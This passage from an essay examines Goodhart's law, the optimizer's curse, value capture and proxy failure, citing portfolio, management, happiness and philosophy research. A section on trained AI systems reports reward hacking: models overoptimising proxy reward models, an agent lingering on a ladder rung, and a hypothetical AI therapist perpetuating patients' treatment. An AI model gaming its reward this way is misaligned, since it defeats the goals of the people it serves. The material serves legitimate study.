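In the examples so far, every option's error came from the same distribution. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes what can happen when some estimates are much noisier than others. Five actions are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, but the agent knows so little about them that the standard deviation is 100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate among the good actions will usually be about 12, and there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one bad action will score higher. An agent who picks the highest estimate therefore gets −17 on average, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

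This is harmful by the agent's own values, even without dishonesty or bias. The search favours the options she understands least, because their scores vary most. A family comparing forty houses would face the same danger if it had visited thirty-nine and seen only photographs of the other.

Investors have run into a version of this problem. In standard portfolio theory, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 versions of this method with the crude rule of putting the same amount of money into every asset. They tested each method on seven datasets, using months that it had not used for its estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal weighting.

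In one dataset, on sectors of the American stock market, the standard optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment, divided by volatility) of 0.38 when the researchers chose it with hindsight, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting. When the optimiser had to rely on past data, its ratio fell to 0.08, because it had put the most money into assets whose past returns happened to make them look better than they were. DeMiguel and his co-authors estimated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

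The investor's errors concern future returns, not her goal. But the arithmetic is the same for anyone who maximises an estimated score, whether she is unsure of the facts or of how much she will value the result. The study also compares the optimised portfolios with a fair standard, a rule that ignored the estimates. They did badly against it, which is a more serious failing than doing worse than predicted.

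### Errors with heavy tails

If errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate will be at least six standard deviations too high only about once in a billion tries. Many other distributions, such as those of financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With some heavy-tailed distributions, an error ten times as large is only a thousand times rarer.

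An invented example shows what happens when an agent raises her standards. Half the options are worth 1 and half are worth −1, so a random choice is worth 0 on average. Each option's score is its value plus an error, and the agent accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold. The table gives the average value of the options she accepts under three error distributions: a standard normal, an exponential in which the chance of an error above x is e^−(x−1), and a heavy-tailed one in which that chance is 1/x³. In the last two, every error is at least 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

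| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, being choosier always helps. With exponential errors, raising the threshold above 2 makes no further difference. With heavy-tailed errors, being choosier helps at first and then does harm. To reach a score of 100, a good option needs an error of 99 and a bad one needs an error of 101, and heavy tails make these almost equally likely. A score that high mostly indicates a huge error, so the agent might as well have chosen at random.

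Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of these results. Let V be the true value of an option and X the error, so that the score is V + X. Their theorem on heavy tails makes four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. It implies that when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
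- Extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Formally, for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Then, as the threshold rises, the average value of the accepted options approaches the average value of all options. A companion theorem also assumes independence and a finite average for V, but it requires V to have no upper limit and the tail of X to shrink very fast, as a normal distribution's does. The average value of the accepted options then rises without limit.

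Kwa and colleagues call the bad case "catastrophic Goodhart", although the agent only does as badly as she would by choosing at random. How bad that is depends on the options. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. A family that picks at random from forty decent houses loses only the time it spent searching, but an agent that picks at random from everything it could do to the house may leave the family with nowhere to live.

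In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to zero, so that pushing the measure further is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that pushing further does harm. The table summarises their results, which all assume that the error is independent of the goal and that any power law has finite variance. In a power law, the probability of a value falls as a fixed power of its size.

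| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Correlation among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero, extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero beyond some point |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Becomes negative |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Becomes negative |

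El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for the case where the goal is uniformly distributed and the errors follow a power law. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it is unsafe to be much more selective than taking the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold for every distribution. In one of their examples where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins only when the agent selects about one option in four million. The thickness of the tails therefore matters at least as much as the overall correlation, and a person can learn little about either from the fact that her measure "usually works".

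Staying close to familiar behaviour may not avoid the problem. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero when two patterns of behaviour are identical and grows as one of them more often produces results that would be rare under the other. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping this divergence arbitrarily small. For example, it could behave as usual 999 times in 1,000 and choose an option overrated by a million the other time. Its average score would rise by 1,000, but its average value would barely change. The theorem does not require errors to be independent of value, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely produce a different policy.

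### Errors that depend on the option

It is a strong assumption that errors are independent of true value, and without it even normally distributed errors can ruin a search. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The agent scores very good and very bad options perfectly, but her scores for ordinary options, those worth between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If she accepts only scores of at least 5, overrated ordinary options outnumber options worth at least 5 by more than ten thousand to one. She will almost always get something worth at most 1, although much better options exist and she has scored them all correctly.

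El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. At every level of true value, the errors average zero and have the same variance. But the worse an option is, the heavier the tail of its error distribution, so the highest scores come mostly from terrible options. This pattern could arise wherever people have studied sensible options closely and reckless ones hardly at all.

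They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user who gradually becomes addicted to it. The measure underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was still 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate systems, the one with the highest measured score (61,099) had a true score of only 986, while the best candidate had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this simple simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates how a measure can correlate well with true value across all the options and still be nearly useless for choosing among the highest-scoring ones.

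David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). One type, regressional Goodhart, is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. In another, extremal Goodhart, the search reaches conditions unlike those in which the measure tracked the value, as with the walker who aimed for 30,000 steps a day.

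Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure that does not cause the thing she values. Healthy people walk more partly because they are healthy, so an ill person who forces herself to walk as much as they do may not become as healthy. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone else manipulates the measure for their own aims. An estate agent who learns that the family gives points for light can fit brighter bulbs before the visit. More searching makes this worse, because the agent has more reason to buy bulbs once many families use the same checklist, and no fixed error distribution captures this effect.

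Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. An agent that optimises a proxy hard enough tends to find the places where the proxy overstates true value, even though it isn't looking for mistakes. According to Arbital, the curse should get worse as an agent becomes more powerful, because a wider search finds smaller flaws.

This tendency is plausible, but it is not a law. Arbital reports Garrabrant's observation that when a measure and a value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest measure is the best way to get a high value. The entry adds that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. The theorems on tails and independence supply some of those conditions. They also make the warning more specific, since a person worried about her goal can ask where her estimates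 are least reliable and whether anyone gains by inflating them.

### Turning up the pressure in trained systems

These ideas are hard to test on people because nobody can measure a person's true utility while she pursues a proxy. With an AI system, researchers can stipulate what counts as true value, hide it from the system, and measure it as they increase the optimisation pressure. Such experiments can show how a proxy fails as a search becomes more intense, but not how large the errors in human goals are or whether a person would notice something going wrong and stop.

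Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Gao and his co-authors replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true preference. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the proxies.

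They turned up the pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, where the system produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score then followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

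Here α governs the initial improvement and β how quickly it reverses. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and the other curve at about 2.7 times its own. If the best-of-n peak came at 100 answers, the formula implies that some gain would remain until about five million. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline less severe.

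*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true preference. But a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

The ordinary optimizer's curse does not fully explain the decline, because with independent normal errors the gold score would have kept rising. Heavy tails could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They think it is more likely that the errors depend on value. Answers that trigger the flaws in a proxy model may also be ones that people would dislike. Alternatively, the reward models in the original experiment may have had heavier tails than the ones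 they tested.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside language. They had simple agents move through grids, trees and random networks of states, using randomly generated true rewards and proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. In 19.3% of their 30,400 data points, true reward rose at first and then fell as the agents were pushed harder to optimize the proxy. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often goals fail in general. But it counts against the view that any imperfect goal becomes harmful once an agent pursues it hard enough.

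Their explanation is geometric. Imagine someone who wants to get as far north-east as possible in a fenced field, but whose instructions mention only north. Walking north also takes her further north-east, until she meets a fence that runs west-north-west. She can still move north by following the fence, but each step now takes her much further west than north, so she ends up less far north-east. If the fence had run east-north-east, the same instructions would have done no harm.

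An agent can divide its time among states and actions in many ways, but only within certain limits. As it improves a proxy for the true goal, it has to change direction each time it reaches one of these limits. After each change the proxy improves more slowly, and these slower directions are more likely to lead away from the true goal, so harm tends to come late. Harm is also less likely when the proxy points in nearly the same direction as the true goal.

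A rise followed by a fall may still leave the agent better off than when it began. *Correlated Proxies* (Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, 2025) sets a stricter test for reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with true reward in the situations a reference agent ordinarily meets, but optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the reference agent gets. Like Neth's actual proxy loss, this test compares the result with carrying on as before rather than with an ideal plan.

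The most recent version of the gold-model experiment measures how much search a given amount of knowledge can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. An agent learns about these values only from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and can move a KL divergence of at most K from its original behaviour. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question, they prove that

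gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The ceiling on the agent's gain depends on the smaller of two quantities, the amount of search and the logarithm of the amount of information. Once the first exceeds the second, more search cannot raise the ceiling, and the agent risks exploiting errors in its proxy. Learning more about what is valuable then raises the ceiling, but very slowly. When every answer is relevant, doubling the ceiling would require increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to about eight trillion.

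Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The greatest gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, including when they made about a third of the comparisons wrong. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. They also found each peak by consulting the gold model, which an agent unsure of its real goal cannot do. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

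Some errors are structured so that even a small one does great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that values a step towards the goal partly for its own sake. In the paper's example, the agent can wait in a neutral state, take an unpleasant step worth −1, and then reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the neutral state for a long time.

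As an invented example, suppose the goal is worth 200 and a round trip takes 100 moves. Repeating the trip earns (200 − 1)/100, or about 2 per move. Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the unpleasant step a reward of 10 instead of −1. Under the proxy, the round trip earns 2.1 per move and staying on the step earns 10, so the agent stays there for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per move, the worst possible result, even though the proxy is exactly right about the goal and its error about the step is small relative to the goal's value.

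Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind produces the worst outcome in their example, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They expect the same danger wherever an agent can't often return to the most rewarding states and can easily linger in states that are useful as steps but unrewarding in themselves. They have not proved this for more complex settings, but they point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

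The confusion can come from how a system learns a person's goals. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for her health. A learner that takes her choice as evidence of what she enjoys will give her more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. Only the learner is mistaken about her goal, so the theorem is not evidence that people confuse their own means and ends.

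Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. A human therapist asks a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value each short success could keep producing one-minute successes indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a responsible provider would notice and correct this fault, but the system might then settle on some other step in the treatment, which would need its own correction.

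## How people come to pursue the measure instead of the value

In the theorems and simulations so far, the agent maximises a proxy from the start, which people seldom do. The walker who aimed for 30,000 steps presumably knew when she started counting that steps and health are different things. By the time she was walking on a sore shin, the way she decided what to do had changed.

In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was the clearest consideration they had,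 and their Fitbits had no similar measure of friendship.

### Value capture

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

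Merely using a measure does not meet the third condition. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels better, and change or drop the target if she doesn't. She is still judging the target by her fuller idea of health. Nguyen has heard many people say that they began this way and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

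Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, while judging each of her articles by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen calls this application capture, because she uses the metric to decide whether she has lived up to her values. This complicates the claim, made by a commenter replying to HungryTurtle, that rational methods would reveal a mistaken goal "if you cared to ask". The academic might ask whether her work is going well, check her citations, and conclude that it is.

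Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants read about each school's mission, talked to people and visited schools, and the differences between schools made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most relied on the list. Schools that served poor local communities fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

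Administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure, but according to Espeland and Sauder, most of the students seemed to care about rank for its own sake. This is hard to establish from what students write online, because an applicant who wants a high rank only to impress employers will sound much like one who has forgotten why rank matters. That doubt applies less to another of Nguyen's examples, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the list, although no concrete reward depended on it.

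### Why people adopt the measure

Nguyen suggests several reasons why people take on a metric as their own value. People tend to trust numbers more than the methods behind them justify, perhaps because numbers are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people more readily accept a claim in a legible typeface, and Nguyen thinks familiar numerals may have a similar effect. A score also brings some of the pleasure of a game, in which the player knows exactly what to do and how well she is doing. Scores also make people easier for others to understand. An academic can justify a year's work to a stranger by naming a highly ranked journal, but might talk for an hour without conveying why a sour paragraph of philosophy delights her.

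If Nguyen is right, success on a clear measure is pleasant partly because it spares people harder questions about what they want. That would support the weakest premise in HungryTurtle's argument, that the pleasure of doing well can keep people from asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) opens by asking, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, "Is this the game you really want to be playing?" HungryTurtle asked nearly the same question in 2012.

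According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his book, nobody ever told Nguyen to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but his colleagues all talked in those terms and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. After ten years he was so bored by his own writing that he nearly left the profession. He stayed, ignored the rankings and wrote about what made him curious. Boredom seems to have prompted him to question the rankings, and someone who enjoyed climbing the list would not have had that prompt.

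Nguyen doubts that an institution could solve the problem with a better metric, because large organisations need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. His example, from the historian Theodore Porter, is the hide, an old English unit of land equal to whatever would support an average family. A hide was small in a fertile valley and large on poor soil, so it measured what people cared about, but only locals could say how big it was. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but acreage doesn't show whether the land can feed a family. The features that make a measure useful to the official also make it a poor personal value, because the person who adopts it can't adjust it.

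On this account, the harm is that the measure fits the person badly. Nguyen draws on Elijah Millgram's view that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how their lives go, with interest and boredom as evidence. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. Instead of staying with the scale, as a captured climber would have, he looked for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from climbing trips happy and rested.

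Nguyen does not think capture is always wrong. A crude shared target may be justified despite its drawbacks when many people have to cooperate, as in a vaccination campaign, and some people buy a Fitbit because they hope its scores will help them overcome their laziness. As capture becomes more complete, it also becomes harder to say what the person has lost. If the step count has entirely replaced a walker's idea of health, she may no longer be doing badly by any value she holds. Nguyen can point to boredom or exhaustion, but he accepts that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic. If the walker is cheerful, he has to claim that other values would have suited her better, which is difficult to check. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in value capture, but attributes it to proxy failure.

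### Treating the measure as the strategy

Accounting researchers have run experiments on a similar substitution, which they call surrogation. For example, a firm whose strategy is to keep its customers happy might measure its progress with a survey. A manager there surrogates if he loses sight of whether customers are happy and acts as though the survey score were the strategy.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested how pay affects this tendency. Participants made decisions as managers of a firm whose measures only partly captured its strategy. Those whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy surrogated more than those whose pay depended on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that participants who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less.

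Incentives alone could explain why a manager chases a score that determines his bonus. But he may also come to mistake the score for the value it measures, which is called surrogation, and pay may not be necessary for that. In *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2022), Paul Black and colleagues report that giving people a measure can produce surrogation even when no money depends on it. These are short exercises with invented firms, so they are better evidence that surrogation happens easily than that it lasts for years, as it did with Nguyen's journals.

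### Proxy failure without a cheat

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, by Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza, gives a more general account. It describes a regulator that has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. For example, in Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government wanted fewer rats and paid for dead ones, and later for tails alone, at one cent each. People soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the government ended the scheme, the breeders released their worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before.

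John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to drift from its goal only if agents gain from raising the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising it that do not serve the goal. Other pressures can counter this one. For example, a company whose managers chase useless indicators may go bankrupt, which limits how far the indicators can drift from profit.

People can come to pursue the measure instead of the value without anyone cheating. In addiction, for example, the competing agents are patterns of neural activity inside one person, which cannot intend to cheat. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how much an action or object is worth. Many drugs raise this signal directly, so the brain overvalues whatever is connected with the drug. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and finds other activities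 less worthwhile.

The journal printed twenty commentaries with the article. The most important objection for someone pursuing her own goals comes from the psychologist Bruce Burns, who points out that mental shortcuts are proxies too. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut can mislead them, as when heavy news coverage makes a rare event seem common, but it does not become less reliable with use. Burns thinks this is because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with her own, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats. If he is right, proxy failure happens mainly when people impose goals on others, and the walker with her own step counter is at much less risk.

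But the two cases also differ because the walker is trying to raise her step count, whereas nobody judging the danger of flying tries to make plane crashes come to mind. Burns's reassurance applies best to measures that people consult but do not try to raise, such as a thermometer reading. Neither the walker nor the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has an opponent, so proxy failure can happen without conflicting aims, although they make it more likely.

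Other commentators asked who decides what the goal is. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu remarked that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and perhaps for someone who is content to be addicted. John and colleagues accept that failure is always relative to a chosen goal. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, proposed that an addictive goal differs from an ordinary one because the person prefers it only temporarily. That fits a drinker who regrets the evening by morning, but it fits less well for the man with the restaurant, who wanted it steadily for more than a decade before changing his mind.

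### Hard goals and narrow goals

Managers set targets largely because targets work. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), by Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, reviews 35 years of research. In the meta-analyses it cites, people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If results are normally distributed, the average person with such a goal did better than 66% to 79% of the people told to do their best. In a 1975 field study, Latham and James Baldes found that drivers told to do their best loaded their logging trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. When given a target of 94%, they reached about 90%.

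A later meta-analysis by Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage, *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (2017), covered 16,523 people and found a smaller average effect of 0.34. That is still a useful gain from something that takes almost no time or money.

Concentrating on a target helps people reach it but can also make them neglect other things. In *Task Revision* (1990), Barry Staw and Richard Boettger gave students a text with faulty content and grammar. Students given the goal of correcting the grammar were less likely to fix the content than students told simply to do their best.

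In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had students make words from sets of letters over several rounds and check their own answers, so the students could overstate their scores. Some students were asked only to do their best, some were given a target, and some were given a target and paid for reaching it. Those who missed a target overstated their scores more often than those without one, whether or not they were offered money. They did so most often when they had fallen just short. In *Susceptibility to the 'Dark Side' of Goal-Setting* (2016), Karen Niven and Colm Healy found that specific goals increased unethical behaviour among working adults only in those already inclined to find moral excuses for it.

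Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman drew on such findings in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), where they argued that goals should come with a warning label. In one of their cases, Sears gave its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009). They objected that their critics used anecdotes and selective citation to challenge a very large body of experiments, and that goal-setting researchers had long known about the pitfalls and how to avoid them.

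Locke and Latham are right that a few corporate scandals can't show how often targets do harm. But their large literature doesn't settle the question either, because most of the studies measure performance on the task the goal names. An experimenter who counts only corrected grammar will report that a grammar goal works and miss the errors left in the content. The two sides are largely measuring different things, and a goal can easily raise the score while lowering the overall quality of the work.

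In all these experiments someone else chose the goal. The students with the grammar goal did what the researchers had asked, and a student who lied for money may have known what he wanted. So the results are evidence about how narrow goals affect people who are given them, but not evidence that people do worse when they think carefully about which goals to adopt and what else they care about. *Goals Gone Wild* itself advises managers to consider whether a target is too narrow before they set it.

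### Looking for the best job

A study of job seekers comes closer to testing thorough pursuit itself. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz followed 548 students at 11 universities and colleges through their final year. They used a questionnaire to measure how far each student was a maximiser, who looks for the best option, or a satisficer, who accepts one that is good enough. Maximisers' starting salaries averaged $44,515, about 20% more than satisficers' $37,085. Yet maximisers were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted, and felt more anxious, stressed and disappointed during the search.

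The students who maximised seem to have got more of the measure and less of the value, but maximising may not be why they felt worse. The researchers did not assign anyone to maximise, and people prone to worry may both search harder and feel worse about whatever they find. The study also ended before the students had spent years in their jobs, so it cannot show whether the extra money eventually made up for an unpleasant job search.

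The result also depends partly on the questionnaire. Schwartz and his colleagues' scale includes items about high standards, imagining alternatives and difficulty in deciding. Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse built a scale that concentrated on wanting the best. In *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?* (2008), they found no link between their measure and lower life satisfaction. High standards may therefore do little harm unless they come with endless searching and second thoughts.

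A high score for maximising also does not mean that a person reasons well. Andrew Parker, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff reported in *Maximizers versus Satisficers* (2007) that self-described maximisers were more likely to avoid decisions, to depend on other people in making them, and to regret them afterwards. Their related study of 360 adults, *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), tested skills such as applying decision rules correctly and ignoring irrelevant differences in wording. People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes from their decisions and seemed to live somewhat better, unlike the self-described maximisers. This is also only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what the worry about efficient pursuit would suggest.

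### Trying to be happy

Pursuing a goal directly might do harm even when the goal is correct. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant, because many pleasures come only to people who are absorbed in something else. He called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. A violinist who keeps checking whether she is enjoying the concert will probably enjoy it less.

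In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003), Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is not obviously cheerful or sad. Listeners told to make themselves as happy as possible ended up less happy than listeners given no such instruction. Continually rating their own happiness also made people feel worse.

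Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) found something similar in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* In a survey of 59 women, those who valued happiness more were less happy, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. In an experiment with 69 women, those who first read an article praising the benefits of happiness enjoyed a happy film clip less than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed with their own feelings. The article did not change how women reacted to a sad clip. Mauss and her colleagues suggest that people in good circumstances expect to be happy and have nothing else to blame when they are not.

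These were small studies, and later work narrows the conclusion. In *Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work* (2013), Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon reported that people asked to try to feel happier while listening to cheerful music by Aaron Copland improved their mood more than people who listened without trying. In *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being* (2015), Brett Ford and colleagues found that a strong motivation to be happy went with lower well-being in the United States and higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, but found no link in Germany.

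In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, which drew on 1,815 people, Felicia Zerwas and colleagues (2024) separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough, which the earlier questionnaire had combined. Only the worrying was associated with lower well-being. The lower well-being therefore seems to come from monitoring and judging one's feelings, which is a poor method of pursuing happiness, and a person who discovers this can choose another method.

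One such method is to plan a day around activities that are usually enjoyable and then pay attention to the activities themselves. In *Prioritizing Positivity* (2014), Lahnna Catalino, Sara Algoe and Barbara Fredrickson found that people who do this reported more positive emotions and fewer symptoms of depression. Sidgwick had already concluded that pursuing happiness rationally requires putting it out of mind some of the time.

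## Whether rationality requires keeping to a mistaken goal

A person who finds that her method defeats her goal can try another method, but if the goal itself is mistaken, she may do better to give it up. Whether she can do that rationally depends on what instrumental rationality requires of someone who has a goal. If it requires her to take the means to any goal she has, the walker with the sore shin is irrational when she goes home at 22,000 steps, but if it also allows her to abandon the target, she can rationally go home.

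### Taking the means or giving up the end

Suppose at nine in the evening the walker still intends to reach 30,000 steps by midnight. She believes she will succeed only if she decides now to go out again, but she doesn't decide to. Philosophers broadly agree that her attitudes are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this kind of incoherence arises only under narrow conditions. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly if she thinks she could sail there. A new doctoral student who intends to graduate need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can form that intention later. The walker is incoherent because she believes that she has to intend the means and that she has to do so now, yet she doesn't.

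Philosophers disagree about which requirement she violates. They have two main ways of stating it:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend the end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then you ought to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** you ought either to intend the means, or to give up the end, or to give up the belief that the end depends on intending the means.

On the narrow reading, a person who has a goal and believes that some means is necessary to achieve it must take that means. On the wide reading, the person must only avoid having the goal and the belief without intending the means, and can do this by giving up the goal, giving up the belief, or intending the means.

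The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, he ought to intend to kill his rival. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", because he seems to create an obligation to do something terrible just by setting a goal. Joseph Raz gives a similar example in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, of a murderer who cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim by making it his goal to kill him. On the wide reading, the ruler can satisfy the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power.

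The problem also arises with bad goals that are not wicked. Alexander Pruss (2023), in *Means inappropriate to ends*, imagines someone whose goal is to be irrational. Reasoning badly would be a suitable means, but it would be odd to conclude that she should reason badly. She should reject the goal. Pruss still thinks a person should be someone who takes means appropriate to her ends, but when the two do not match, the fault may lie in the ends. He thinks "stupid ends", like unjust laws, have no normative force.

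A defender of the narrow reading can avoid concluding that the ruler ought to intend the killing by denying that "rationality requires it" implies "you ought to do it". The ruler would then be rationally required to intend the killing even though he ought not to. But then it is unclear why the walker should care that rationality requires her to go out again.

### Ends a person cannot give up

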